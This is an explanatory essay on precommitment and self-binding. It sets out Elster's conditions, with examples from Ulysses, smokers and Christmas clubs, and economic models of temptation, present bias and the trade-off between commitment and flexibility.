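# Precommitment and the choices it leaves open: Jon Elster's account compared with plans that stop reconsideration

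## Preferences that change, and why someone would want fewer options

Precommitment, also called self-binding, means doing something now to make a certain choice more likely later, by changing the options one will have, their drawbacks, or what one will know about them. In the classic example, from Homer, Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song drew sailors to shipwreck, so he had his crew tie him to the mast before the ship came within earshot. Other people hand their car keys to a friend before a party, or pay into a savings account that stays locked until December. Such arrangements are called commitment devices. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have written about precommitment, and Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, has returned to it several times since 1979.

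It needs explaining because, on the usual account of choice, nobody should want it.

### Choosing from a set

On the usual account, a person chooses one thing from a set of options. Elster (1989), in *Desires and Opportunities*, describes this as two filters on the actions one could imagine the person taking. The first consists of physical, economic, legal and psychological constraints, which rule out most of these actions and leave the person's opportunity set. The second is a mechanism, such as rational choice or a social norm, that determines which of the remaining actions the person carries out. A feasible option is an action the person is able to take at the moment of choice, and A denotes the set of feasible options.

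Now suppose that some options disappear and leave a smaller set, B, every member of which was already in A. Could B be better for the person than A? It seems not. Whatever she would have picked from B is still there in A, and she can ignore the rest. If u(x) is a number for how good option x is by her lights, then a set is worth as much as its best member:

U(A) = the largest u(x) among the options x in A

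If a set of options is worth only as much as its best member, adding options never makes the set worse. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who likewise consider a set at least as good as any of its subsets, but he also allowed two sets combined to be strictly better than either alone. He showed that people with such preferences behave as if uncertain about their future tastes. A diner who expects to want fish tomorrow, but is not sure, has a reason to book a table where she can also get steak.

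In everyday life, people usually prefer to have more options. Elster (2000) grants in *Ulysses Revisited* that they would rather have more money and more jobs to choose from, and then turns to the exceptions.

### The bowl of cashews

The economist Richard Thaler described one exception in his Nobel lecture, which Chicago Booth published. As a graduate student at the University of Rochester, he put out a large bowl of cashews for some fellow economics students to eat with drinks before dinner. They soon finished half of it. Thaler took the bowl to the kitchen pantry, and everyone thanked him. They then began to wonder why, since anyone who wanted to stop eating could have stopped and, by the formula above, losing the nuts could make no one better off.

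A contains two options, *stop now* and *go on eating*, and B contains only *stop now*. The guests preferred B. The formula goes wrong because it assumes that the guests judge the sets by the same ranking they will later use to choose from them. Suppose instead that a guest has ranking u while he thinks about his dinner and ranking v once the bowl is at his elbow, and that u puts stopping first while v puts eating first. If the bowl stays, he will follow v and go on eating. If it is removed, he will stop, which u ranks higher, so B is worth more by u.

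The argument for a smaller set of options depends on a change in preferences that the person can predict and would rather not act on. A guest who expected his present good sense to last would see no point in moving the bowl. If he knew only that his tastes might change, but not which way, Kreps's case for keeping options open would apply again.

There is another reading of the cashews, on which the guests' preferences never changed. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, consider a woman who in the morning prefers a vegetarian lunch and at noon craves a hamburger. They say that a person has a preference for commitment when she strictly prefers some subset of A to A itself. In their model she may want the hamburger off the menu even though she would not have ordered it, because resisting it costs her something. They value a menu as follows:

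U(A) = the largest u(x) + v(x) among the options in A, minus the largest v(y) among the options in A

Here u ranks the dishes as she would if she could commit to one in advance, and v measures how tempting each dish is. Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 4 and v = 4. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 10, and a menu with only the hamburger is worth 4 + 4 − 4 = 4. If the menu has both, she orders the vegetarian dish because its sum is higher (10 against 8), but subtracting the hamburger's temptation of 4 leaves the menu worth 6. She eats the same lunch as she would from the vegetarian-only menu but is worse off by 4. If the hamburger's v rises to 8, its sum is 12, so she orders it, and the menu with both dishes is worth 12 − 8 = 4, the same as a menu with only the hamburger.

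Thaler and Hersh Shefrin modelled a person as a far-sighted "planner" in charge of a "doer" who cares only about present pleasure. The planner can use commitment, or can make the doer feel guilty so that indulging is less enjoyable.

The choice between these readings often doesn't matter for predicting what people do. Gul and Pesendorfer point out that when temptation always wins, their model and the older one with changing preferences imply the same behaviour. The choice matters more for judging whether the person gains. If her preferences really change between morning and noon, removing the hamburger serves her morning preferences but goes against her noon ones, and it is unclear which should count. If they do not change, she is better off without the temptation.

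### Three sources of change

Passion is the most familiar source of preference change. A craving, a rage or a fright alters what a person wants to do, then passes. A craving for a hamburger is a mild case. People can also use passion to bind themselves. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster observes that people may precommit themselves against anger, but also to anger, in order to get their way.

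Impatience can change a person's preferences merely because time passes. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagines looking forward to champagne on 26 September. If the weight he gives that pleasure depends on the date being his birthday, it will be the same in June as in August. If it depends on how far off the date is, it will probably grow as the day comes nearer. Strotz showed that when weights depend on distance in time, a person's plans stay the same only if the weights decline at a constant rate with that distance. He supposed that most people's weights do not, because they overvalue whatever is close at hand. This leads people to make resolutions "starting next month", and smokers to keep deciding that the next cigarette will be the last. Strotz noticed that the United States Army customarily gave volunteers a furlough from the day they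 enlisted, which suited men who wanted to serve but not right away.

Time inconsistency occurs when the plan a person prefers now will no longer be the one they prefer when the time comes to carry it out. Strotz excluded ordinary changes of mind. His consumer correctly predicts his future desires and means but still abandons the plan. Shefrin (2025) gives the everyday example of people who put off until tomorrow what they could do today, then keep procrastinating when tomorrow comes.

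The third source is another party's response, and here the person's tastes need not change. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house and a seller who knows it. The buyer would like to refuse any price above $16,000. But if the seller holds out for $19,000, paying is better than losing the house, so the refusal that looked best as a plan is no longer best when the time comes. The buyer solves this by betting $5,000 with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, and the seller can see that. He binds himself to influence the seller, not to guard against a weakness of his own.

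### Strotz's two answers

People understood precommitment long before anyone had a theory of it. In *On Anger*, Seneca praised Julius Caesar for burning letters that might have made him angry with the people who wrote them. He also pointed to people who know they cannot hold their wine and tell their servants to take them away from the party. Spinoza remarked that kings follow Ulysses's example when they instruct their judges to disregard any command against the law, even the king's own.

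The modern discussion dates from around 1956, when Strotz and Schelling published on quite different problems. Schelling was interested in adversaries. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea in graduate school from reading reviews of a famous book on game theory, rather than the book itself, and that five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations then kept giving him examples. He applied it to managing oneself only later. Strotz began with a single consumer spreading a fixed stock of goods over time, and opened his paper with Ulysses. According to *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, an article on the psychiatrist George Ainslie's website, Strotz was the first theorist to trace the wish for commitment to a basic inconsistency in how people weigh delayed rewards, but economists did not pursue the idea immediately.

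Strotz asked what someone can do when he finds that he keeps going back on his own plans. He has two strategies if he notices the pattern, but is a spendthrift if he never does.

Someone who expects his preferences to change can precommit, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for his future self. Strotz's examples are mostly domestic. People save through Christmas Clubs and insurance policies, at rates of return that are hard to justify except as precommitment. Strotz took his annual salary in twelve monthly payments when he could have had it in nine, although he admits he could have used the interest. He calls joining the army the "supreme device open to most people", with marriage as a possible exception.

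A person whose preferences will change can also adopt what Strotz calls consistent planning, which means rejecting any plan he knows he will not follow and choosing the best of the rest. He treats his own future behavior as a limit on what he can have, like his budget. A man who knows he will spend whatever is in his pocket on Saturday drops the plan of saving from Saturday's money and asks what he should do on Friday, knowing how he will act the next day. He makes no binding commitment and decides afresh each day.

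Strotz thought precommitment would always be the preferable strategy in a world without uncertainty, because it lets a person have the plan he actually wants. He thought it was rare because people do not know their future tastes and opportunities, and will even pay to keep a wider choice open. He offered this as an observation about behaviour, a quarter of a century before Kreps made the same point. Anyone deciding whether to bind himself has to weigh a change he can foresee against the possibility of others he cannot.

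### What happens inside B

B contains the options left after a precommitment takes effect. In the cashew story only one is left, so there is nothing more to decide, which is unusual. Strotz's twelve payments settled when his money would arrive and left him to decide each month how to spend it. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner can rule out the hamburger by going to a vegetarian restaurant, but the restaurant serves an unhealthy dessert, and she needs self-control to resist it. Seneca's drinker lets his servants decide the rest of his evening, and a recruit lets his officers decide much of the next few years.

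Precommitment acts on the first of Elster's two filters by narrowing the opportunity set from A to B. It leaves open who or what then chooses from B, and whether that choice is thought through. The person may still deliberate, weighing the reasons for and against each remaining option, as Strotz presumably did with his monthly pay. Nothing in the narrowing prevents this, but the choice may also fall to somebody else or to a habit.

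The answer depends partly on whether the person removed an option, made it less appealing or planned not to take it. Thaler could have removed the cashews by flushing them down the toilet, which he mentions as something a stronger temptation might have called for. Instead he put the bowl in the pantry, where a guest could still have gone on eating, but only by walking to the kitchen and facing some embarrassment. Strictly speaking, the feasible set was still A. An option is admissible, however, only if it is still a candidate when the person chooses, and a feasible option may have been ruled out by a deterrent or a plan. If the walk was enough to rule out the nuts, the guests chose as though from B. It might not have been enough for a hungrier guest.

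The remaining way leaves the bowl on the table. A guest decides that he has had his last handful. Eating more is still feasible and carries no new penalty. Only his decision makes *go on eating* inadmissible, and it works only as long as he does not reconsider, that is, reopen the question he had settled. Once he starts asking himself whether one more would really hurt, he is choosing from A again, by whatever ranking he now has.

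Strotz's paper briefly covers cases like this guest's. He noted that a consumer who does not reconsider for a while follows his original plan during that time. In a footnote, he suggested that all deliberate action through time involves precommitment over short intervals, as when someone adjusts the flow from a tap and lets the water run before adjusting it again. But he did not think that having made a plan was a reason to keep to it, and he thought it was not rational to go on obeying a plan because it was once the best when it no longer is. A guest who has sworn off the cashews and now wants them would need some reason not to reconsider, and Strotz's theory does not provide one.

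## Ulysses at the mast: how Elster defines binding oneself

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Jon Elster set out five conditions for binding oneself, one of which is that the person must change something in the world outside his own head. By this definition, a guest who swears off the cashews but leaves the bowl on the table has not bound himself. Elster took his model from Homer, whose story is less simple than it looks because Ulysses relies on more than the ropes.

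### The ropes and the wax

In book 12 of the *Odyssey*, the goddess Circe warns Ulysses about the Sirens before he and his crew leave her island. On her advice he stops his men's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. Once the ship comes within earshot, he cannot jump overboard, take the helm or free himself. He can still listen, which was the purpose of the arrangement. He can also want to go to the Sirens as badly as any sailor before him, and he can plead to be released. Reason Foundation's *Commit Yourself* has him order the crew to ignore all his pleas until they are past the danger, presumably because he expected to plead. In Homer he signals to his men with his eyebrows to let him go, and two of them get up and tie him tighter.

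The ropes limit what Ulysses can do, but his men's hands are free. They could steer for the rocks or cut him loose, but they do neither because the wax in their ears keeps them from hearing the song. The crew can't be tied up because somebody has to row, and Ulysses doesn't use wax because he wants to hear the song.

Ulysses also put wax in his crew's ears. Elster mentions this in the *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000) to *Ulysses Unbound*. By then he had come to suspect that people who write constitutions are mostly binding others.

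The crew also have a decision to make. Krzysztof Pelc, a professor of international relations at Oxford, opens his essay *Ulysses Unbound* (2026), which shares its title with Elster's book, with a question he likes to put to graduate students: how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust? Ulysses gives orders before the song and countermands them during it, and the crew could untie him, so they must choose which orders to obey. He gave them a rule for this situation in advance, but they still have to follow it.

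Elster saw Ulysses as neither fully rational nor helpless. A fully rational Ulysses would have listened to the Sirens unbound and sailed on. The one in the poem, "being weak and knowing it", got the same result by having himself tied to the mast. Elster thought this case called for a theory of imperfect rationality, with precommitment as its main technique. Philosophers have since drawn similar distinctions. *Ulysses' will*, which models self-control as a game between a person's earlier and later selves, holds that someone who uses external constraints in this way shows self-control but not willpower.

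### Five conditions and a smoker

Elster set out five conditions that any definition of binding oneself should meet. Rothwell (2025) quotes them all in *Ulysses Rebound*, a philosophy dissertation on commitment and constitutions. They concern an act at an earlier time, t1, and a decision at a later time, t2. Elster's favourite example, a smoker who wants to stop, shows which cases each condition includes and excludes.

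The act at t1 must be intended to make a certain decision at t2 more probable. A smoker who throws away his last pack so that he will have nothing to smoke tonight meets this condition. A smoker who leaves her pack at home by mistake does not, even if she smokes just as little. Rothwell uses the forgetful smoker to show that Elster was interested in people who manage themselves, not in people who are lucky. The act need not guarantee the decision, so the man who threw his pack away meets the condition even if he later begs a cigarette from a colleague.

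The next condition is that if the act changes the options available at t2, the new set must not include the old one. At least one option the smoker would have had without acting must be missing. Suppose he saves up for a course of nicotine patches. Next month he can do everything he could have done anyway, and he can also afford the patches. This may well help him stop, but it removes none of his options, so he has made an investment and not bound himself. On Rothwell's reading, the condition distinguishes precommitment from ordinary saving, in which people give up something now to have more later. It does not apply to acts that leave the options unchanged and change only what the smoker wants.

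The act must also "set up some causal process in the external world". Handing the pack to his wife or paying a clinic to treat him would meet this condition, but a vow in front of the bathroom mirror would not. The condition also excludes the guest at the cashew bowl.

The resistance the smoker has to overcome to bind himself at t1 must be smaller than the resistance he would have met at t2 if he had not bound himself. Throwing the pack away just after a cigarette takes much less resolve than turning one down over coffee the next morning. If he plans instead to build up his discipline at the gym, getting there may take as much willpower as not smoking, in which case he gains nothing.

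The philosopher Bruno Verbeek objects to this condition in *Rational Self-Commitment* (2007), pointing out that whether an act restricts later options does not depend on how easy the act was. This is true of the ropes, which would have held Ulysses just as well if he had hated being near the mast. But Elster was looking for a remedy for weakness of will, and an act that only strong-willed people could bring themselves to perform would not help the weak-willed.

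Rothwell's own example is a smoker who steadily reduces the number of cigarettes she allows herself each day. Her plan is easy to begin, so it meets the condition about resistance. But unless somebody else holds the packs and hands out the ration, each day's limit is just another decision she makes, and nothing in the outside world enforces it.

Finally, binding oneself must be an act, not an omission. Elster's reason is that a person who prefers not to leave a state may never have chosen to enter it. A smoker who happens to live on an island with no tobacconist may be glad of that and stay, but his staying does not show that he would have moved there to stop smoking. Elster was thinking of upbringing. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin had proposed that parents may use their power only in ways the child will eventually see as correct. Elster replied that almost any upbringing can produce adults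 who approve of it.

Elster admitted that acts and omissions are hard to tell apart, and Rothwell's example of genuine self-binding supports him. In it, a smoker who has run out of cigarettes refuses to buy more. This appears to be an omission, which he has to repeat at every shop he passes. If he throws away cigarettes he still has, as Rothwell also suggests, he clearly acts.

### How much has to disappear

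In Verbeek's paraphrase of Elster, a person commits himself when his options at t2 are a proper subset of those he would otherwise have had. A proper subset of A contains nothing that is not in A and leaves out at least one thing that is. Elster's wording in 1979 is weaker:

Elster: at least one option in A is missing from B.

Verbeek's paraphrase: at least one option in A is missing from B, and every option in B was already in A.

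Elster's condition is broader than the paraphrase. It requires the person to lose an option but allows him to gain others in the process.

Verbeek supplies an example of his own. His Ulysses works in an office and passes a bar called the Sirens on the way home to Penelope. The friends inside will call him over, and if he joins them he will be late for dinner. Suppose that he goes to an evening lecture so that they will not see him. Without the lecture his options are:

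A = {go home, enter the bar}

With it they are:

B = {stay to the end, slip out early and go home}

He can no longer enter the bar but can now attend the lecture, so the two sets of options only partly overlap. Verbeek thinks this might well count as commitment and criticizes Elster's definition for excluding it, but only the paraphrase of the definition does so. Elster's own wording requires only that some option in A be missing from B, and *enter the bar* is such an option.

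The difference affects one of Elster's main examples, a smoker who tells his friends that he is giving up. Elster says that this removes the option "Continue to smoke without any sarcastic comments". Before the announcement, the smoker could smoke in peace or abstain (A). Afterwards, he can smoke and listen to his friends' sarcastic remarks, or abstain (B). Smoking and listening to the remarks was not in A, because nobody had any reason to be sarcastic before the announcement. B is therefore not a proper subset of A, so the smoker has committed himself by Elster's wording but not by the paraphrase.

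This result depends on describing the options in some detail. If they are simply *smoke* and *abstain*, the announcement changes neither, and A and B are the same. But if the options are described in too much detail, every act removes one. A smoker who saves up for patches loses the option of smoking with an empty savings account, so he too would count as having bound himself. One way to avoid this is to count an option as lost only if the smoker, at the moment of temptation, would rank it above whatever replaces it. The announcement then removes an option, because he would rather smoke in peace than smoke and listen to jokes, but saving does not, because he would not rather smoke with no savings. Elster's five conditions do not include this rule, but his example needs something like it.

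Rothwell is sometimes stricter. She argues that a person who tends to misuse prescription drugs has not precommitted by leaving them in another room, because fetching them is still easy, whereas a dispenser that limits the supply would count for more. Yet she also stresses that the smoker who told his friends can still smoke, and has lost only the option of smoking without sarcastic comments. By the same reasoning, leaving the drugs in another room is also a precommitment, because it removes the option of taking one without getting up. It is a weak precommitment, which will stop only a person who does not much want the drug.

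The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro distinguishes binding, which makes an act impossible, from constraining, which makes it harder. Elster often uses one word for both. The ropes bind Ulysses, and the sarcastic friends constrain the smoker. Elster's five conditions cover both cases, and economists usually use "precommitment" for both as well.

### Why a bare decision does not count

Elster calls a vow a "decision to decide". To exclude such vows, he requires that binding oneself involve a process in the outside world. His commentators report different reasons for the exclusion.

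On Rothwell's account, Elster's case for binding oneself rests on experience. Elster thinks that steeling oneself tends to have very little effect, though he does not think it is bound to fail. People look for ways to bind themselves because they know that their will is weak. Someone who swore off cigarettes in January and again in March, and was smoking within the week each time, has reason to doubt the vow he is thinking of making in June. In Elster's phrase, "present failure will predict future failure". It would be irrational for him to rely on strength he knows he lacks, so he should deposit his will in some external structure for the time being.

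Verbeek traces the doubt to Elster's idea of preference, on which a person prefers x to y if and only if he chooses x when he could have either. Nobody can then choose against his preference. If the smoker's preference changes by the evening, his morning vow cannot help him, and if he does abstain, his preference had not changed after all. His only remedy is to change the options he will have.

The two arguments differ in strength. The argument from preference makes it impossible by definition for a vow to hold against a changed preference. The argument from experience gives a forecast, which would be quite different for a person whose vows usually hold. Elster's concession that steeling oneself sometimes works fits the forecast better, since it fits the definition only if the person's preference never really changed in any such case. If the doubt rests on the forecast, how well decisions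 hold has to be observed and may vary from person to person. Verbeek rejects the doubt in any case, and argues that a decision to go home can itself make going home rational.

Elster also left unclear what counts as an external structure. Rothwell takes it to mean any deliberate change to one's surroundings that makes the desired behaviour more likely. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has asked whether a friend who keeps a drinker's car keys is a causal process at all, since the friend has to judge when to return them. Ulysses depended on his crew in much the same way.

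### The methods of 1979

Near the end of his discussion, Elster listed ways people deal with their own weakness, sorted by what the person manipulates: the options, his character, the information he will have, or what Elster called "inner space". Of the examples below, the walk in the mountains and the announcement to friends are Elster's, and the rest were added for illustration.

| What the person manipulates | Method | What a smoker might do |
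|---|---|---|
| Options | Make the act physically impossible | Go for a long walk in the mountains, where he can get no cigarettes |
| Options | Change the rewards with a public side bet | Tell his friends that he is giving up |
| Character | Strengthen his willpower | Practise on smaller temptations |
| Character | Change his desires | Take a treatment that makes tobacco taste foul |
| Information | Change his beliefs | Have a hypnotist convince him that the next cigarette will kill him, and then make him forget the hypnotist |
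| Information | Avoid certain signals | Stay away from the café where everyone smokes |
| Inner space | Make a private side bet | Tell himself that if he smokes today he will never stop |
| Inner space | Plan consistently | Make only those plans that he expects to keep |

A side bet is an extra stake that a person attaches to a choice. When the smoker announces that he is giving up, he stakes his standing with his friends, which he will lose if he fails. In a private side bet, he stakes his own hope of stopping. He treats today's cigarette as a test of whether he will ever stop, so if he smokes it, he loses that hope as well as one smokeless day.

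The private bet resembles the public one in most respects. The smoker makes it on purpose, and it takes less effort than abstaining. It also removes an option, because he can no longer smoke and still think of himself as about to quit. It fails Elster's definition only because nothing outside the smoker has changed. He alone judges whether he has lost and collects on the bet, so by evening he can decide that today was a special case, an excuse his friends would not accept so easily.

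Consistent planning, which Strotz had offered as the alternative to precommitment, is even further from meeting Elster's definition of binding oneself. The planner takes the later decisions he expects to make as given and does not try to make any of them more likely. He also starts no causal process in the outside world.

Elster counts methods that work on character as ways of binding oneself, even though willpower and desires are as much inside a person as his vows, which do not count. This is probably because the smoker changes his desires through something outside himself, such as a treatment, a therapist or a change of company, and the process, once under way, does not depend on his resolve from one evening to the next.

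It can be hard to say whether a method of binding oneself changes a person's preferences or his options. Verbeek mentions a man who deposits a large sum with a friend and tells the friend to keep it if the man enters the bar. Verbeek classes this as a way of making sure that the man will still prefer to go home, whereas Elster puts side bets among the methods that change the options. Both classifications fit, depending on how the options are described. The deposit makes the man like the option *enter the bar* less, but it removes the option *enter the bar and keep my money* without changing his tastes.

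Elster thought the most important of these methods were probably changing the rewards and changing one's desires, and that in everyday cases a combination of the two was usually the most efficient. Making an act physically impossible is often out of the question or demands too great a sacrifice. A smoker who left his work and family to live in a cigarette-free mountain valley would be doing something far harder than refusing a cigarette with his morning coffee, so the move would fail the condition that binding oneself be the easier course. Strengthening the will has a similar flaw. Elster thought it would often be overkill, and that a person able to do it might no longer have the problem.

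Elster compared the difficulty to a hill. More willpower lets a person climb steeper slopes, and a change in his desires makes the slope gentler. A smoker who has stopped wanting cigarettes needs hardly any will to refuse one. But he can lose the desire only through many separate refusals, and at first each one is beyond his strength. For some months he refuses because he does not want to hear his friends' jokes, and meanwhile he acquires a settled disposition (Elster uses the Greek word *hexis*) that makes refusing come naturally, whether or not his friends are watching. Elster offered this as his judgement of what usually works, not as an experimental result. He thus rated the method everyone associates with Ulysses below two others, and Rothwell suspects he had forgotten this by the time he concluded that constitutions may not bind anyone.

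### Reasons and devices in 2000

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster revised his classification to separate people's reasons for binding themselves from the devices they use. The book lists five reasons. Elster's summary of the opening chapter names passion, preference change and two kinds of time inconsistency, one caused by impatience and the other by how another party will respond, as with Schelling's house buyer. The fifth is self-interest. A man may sign a standing order to a charity because he expects that, with the money in his hand, he would find good reasons to keep it.

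People can bind themselves in eight ways: by eliminating options, imposing costs on them, creating rewards, creating delays, changing their preferences, investing in bargaining power, inducing ignorance in themselves or inducing passion. Several of these come from the older catalogue. Delay, bargaining power and passion are new, and strengthening the will has dropped out.

It helps to keep the reasons for precommitment separate from the devices, because a device can work very well against one of the five reasons and be useless against another. For example, a smoker might keep his cigarettes in a box with a timer, which opens an hour after he presses the button. He can't smoke now, but he can in an hour. If his problem is a passing craving, this delay may be all he needs, since the craving may well be over before the box opens. If he fears that he will gradually come to see nothing wrong with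 smoking, the delay won't protect him.

The newer list is also wider than the 1979 conditions. A smoker whose sister promises him a holiday if he stops can still smoke on the same terms as before, but he has a better reason not to. A union that builds up a strike fund before negotiations adds to what it can do. Neither case easily meets a condition that some existing option be removed.

Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, takes up the traditional claim that precommitment is a cold decision that forestalls hot decisions later. Ulysses and the smoker both fit that description, but Elster's 1979 conditions do not require the earlier decision to be cold. A woman in a rage at her brother might delete his number and block his calls so that she will not be able to relent at Christmas. She acts on purpose, loses an option and changes something outside herself. Cutting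 him off now is easier than refusing him in December would be, and it is an act, not an omission. By the 1979 conditions, she has bound herself just as Ulysses did. The conditions require the self that does the binding to be earlier, but not calmer or wiser, so they do not answer Pelc's question about which Ulysses the crew should trust.

### What is left to choose

The same conditions are equally neutral about what comes after the binding. Three of them concern the act at t1 and its effects: any change in the options must remove something from A, the act must start a causal process in the outside world, and the person must act rather than omit to act. The other two also involve the decision at t2: the act must be meant to make that decision more probable, and it must meet less resistance than the decision would have met without it. None of the conditions ranks the options in B or picks one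 out.

The smoker who went walking in the mountains so that he could not smoke can still spend the evening at the hut reading, playing cards, quarrelling with his companions or sleeping. His precommitment succeeds equally whichever he does, and it doesn't settle which he should choose. If he wants a good evening, he must compare the options himself. Elster's definition applies whether he does this or picks up the cards without thinking, because they are there.

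The exception is when binding leaves a person only one option, which settles what they do. Ulysses has almost no choice about where he is on the ship, but he can still shout or keep quiet, and his men still have to sail it.

When a person only attaches a penalty to an unwanted act, the act remains an option, and he has to decide about it each time. Suppose a smoker has told his friends that he is quitting. An evening cigarette is worth 5 to him, and his friends' remarks would take away 7. With the friends in the room, smoking leaves him 2 worse off than abstaining, so he abstains. If he goes out onto the balcony, where he thinks there is a one-half chance that somebody notices, the expected penalty falls to 3.5. Smoking now leaves him 1.5 better off, so he smokes. The announcement only lowers the value of smoking on the balcony, and a stronger craving or a darker balcony will offset that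 reduction.

He may often decide, after that calculation, to smoke, and still have bound himself in Elster's sense. If he smoked on nine evenings out of ten before he told his friends and smokes on six out of ten now, he has deliberately made not smoking more likely, as the definition requires.

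## Savings accounts that block early spending

Banks have offered precommitment accounts for more than a century. Members of a Christmas Club pay a little into a special account each week and get the money back in time to buy presents. Merkel Landis, the treasurer of a trust company in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, started the first known club in 1909. About 350 customers saved roughly $28 each, and the company paid them on 1 December.

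Christmas clubs are poor investments. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Christmas clubs hang on*, a bank in Billings, Montana, paid 0.4 percent interest. Bankrate's *Are Christmas club accounts still a good idea?* describes the return as negligible and the purpose as keeping people's money safe from themselves. An ordinary savings account would hold the same money and let the customer withdraw it at any time, which can only be better under the usual theory of choice.

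### A treat in November

Economists usually explain the appeal of a locked account with present-biased discounting. A present-biased person counts what she can enjoy now at its full value and multiplies the value of anything later by a fixed fraction, her bias. If her bias is 0.5, a pleasure counts for half as much whether it comes next month or next year. Economists often add a second discount for ordinary impatience, which grows with the delay, but the example below leaves it out.

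Suppose a saver has enough money for one purchase. She could buy herself a treat in November, or she could buy her children either toys or books in December.

| Purchase | Worth when she buys it | As she counts it in January | As she counts it in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat (November) | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Toys (December) | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Books (December) | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

In January all the purchases are in the future, so the saver halves the value of each and still ranks the toys first and the treat last. By November she can have the treat immediately, so she counts its full value, but she still halves the value of the toys and books, which are in the future. She now values the treat at 10 and the toys at 8. She has learned nothing new and likes toys as much as before. Her January plan fails only because the date has changed, which makes it an example of Strotz's time inconsistency.

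If she foresees this, she may not bother to save at all. *Commitment*, a chapter of an online textbook on behavioural economics, gives an example. A man with a bias of 0.5, which halves the value he puts on later pleasures, wants a jacket worth 45 to him and needs three months to save for it. He could instead spend his money as it comes, for a pleasure of 10 a month. In the first month the jacket counts as 22.5 and spending as 10 + 5 + 5 = 20, so he would like to save. A month later he could spend two months' money at once, which counts as 20 + 5 = 25, more than the jacket's 22.5. If he knows in the first month that he will give in, he compares spending all along, worth 20, with saving for one month and then giving in, worth 15, and so he spends from the start.

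If the shop offers lay-by, he can pay a deposit, and the shop will keep the jacket until he has paid the rest. The fee costs him 1. The jacket now counts as 21.5, which is more than 20, and he cannot spend the money he has already paid the shop. He pays a fee for something he could have done for free if he had trusted himself. People who accept a low interest rate from a Christmas Club do much the same.

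The saver with the children gains in the same way. A locked account leads her to buy the toys, which she values at 8 in January, instead of the treat, which she values at 5. She would accept a very poor interest rate for that. But the lock must cover the weeks when she wants the treat. Bankrate notes that many clubs release the money around 1 November. That is just when she starts to want the treat, so the Carlisle club's date, 1 December, would suit her better.

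### Toys or books

The account removes the treat from her options, leaving the toys and the books. It restricts only when she can withdraw the money, so she still has to choose between them. If nothing changes, she will buy the toys, because on the withdrawal date they are worth 16 to her and the books 15.

But suppose that early in December her daughter becomes absorbed in a series of novels, and the books are now worth 18. The saver has her money and both shops are open, so she compares the two again and buys the books.

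Someone else might have guarded against the November temptation by deciding in January to buy the toys and carrying out that plan without review. If the plan holds, he also skips the treat, but he buys toys worth 16 when he could have had books worth 18, a loss of 2. The saver with the locked account avoids this loss because the account blocks only the early spending she distrusts herself about, and she can still choose the books. Plans that resist review also have advantages, which should be weighed against losses like this one.

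The account can still leave her worse off if her car breaks down in November, because it blocks the repair as well as the treat. Suppose the repair is worth 30 to her at that moment. In January it would have counted as 15, far above the toys at 8, so even then she would have wanted to spend the money on the repair. When she opened the account, she could choose how much of her money to lock up but could not write an exception for every such event.

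### How much choice to leave open

Kreps's work on flexibility gives her a reason to lock up little of her money. Suppose she thinks in January that the books are equally likely to turn out to be worth 12 or 18. If she had to choose then, she would choose the toys, which are worth 16, over the books, which are worth 15 on average. If she waits, she can buy the toys when the books are worth 12 and the books when they are worth 18. That gives her 17 on average, so keeping both options open is worth 1 to her.

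In Gul and Pesendorfer's work on temptation, a saver has a reason to lock up more of her money even if she would never spend it early, because the lock spares her the effort of resisting the temptation.

In *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), Amador, Werning and Angeletos asked what a person should do who has reasons both to restrict later choices and to keep them open. In earlier models with temptation alone, the best course was to remove every later choice, while a person who faces no temptation does best to remove none.

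In their model a person divides a fixed sum, y, between two periods. Call them November and December, and suppose she sets the rules in October. If c is what she spends in November and k what she keeps for December, then c + k cannot exceed y. In November she finds out how much she needs money that month. The authors call this a taste shock and write it θ (theta). A cold month or a broken car would raise it. In October she does not know θ, and she values a division of the money as follows:

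October: the average, over all values of θ, of θU(c) + W(k)

November: θU(c) + βW(k)

U and W measure the satisfaction she gets from spending in each month, and β (beta) is her bias. The bias drops out in October because both months are still in the future and it reduces the weight of both equally. She therefore agrees with her November self about how much a broken car matters and disagrees only about how much December matters.

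Only the saver can observe θ. If the bank could observe it too, they could write a contract that released the right sum for each need, and temptation would do no harm. But a saver with a bias of 0.8 and a need of 1 divides her money just as an unbiased saver with a need of 1.25 would, so nobody can tell them apart by their spending.

In October she chooses which ways of dividing the money to permit, and in November she picks the permitted division she then likes best. She can permit a single division, every possible one, or a set with gaps in it. She can also include options that waste some of the money, such as a withdrawal with a fee. Amador and colleagues looked for the set that is best by her October standards.

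### A floor under savings

They found that the best set of choices always includes a minimum level of savings that binds the people with the greatest needs. For example, suppose she has $900, her bias is 0.8, and her need is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. Suppose too, as is common, that each additional 1 percent of spending in a month adds the same satisfaction. Under their formula, she should have to keep at least $400 for December, so she can spend no more than $500 in November.

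| Need in November (θ) | Spending she would want in October | Spending if nothing restricts her | Spending if she must keep $400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $300 | $346 | $346 |
| 0.75 | $386 | $435 | $435 |
| 1 | $450 | $500 | $500 |
| 1.25 | $500 | $549 | $500 |
| 1.5 | $540 | $587 | $500 |

In October, she would want to spend no more than $540 in November, even if her need turned out to be as great as possible. If she spends more than that, temptation must be part of the reason. Being allowed to spend more would therefore never let her act on new information in a way she would have approved in October, so she loses nothing by forbidding it.

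She would do better with a still lower limit. A limit just under $540 binds her whenever her need is about 1.2 or more. Her need in those cases averages about 1.35, for which she would want in October to spend about $517. Lowering the limit therefore helps her on average, although it hurts her if her need is 1.5. She should keep lowering it until it is right for the average need among the cases where it binds. This happens at $500, where it binds for needs from 1 to 1.5, which average 1.25.

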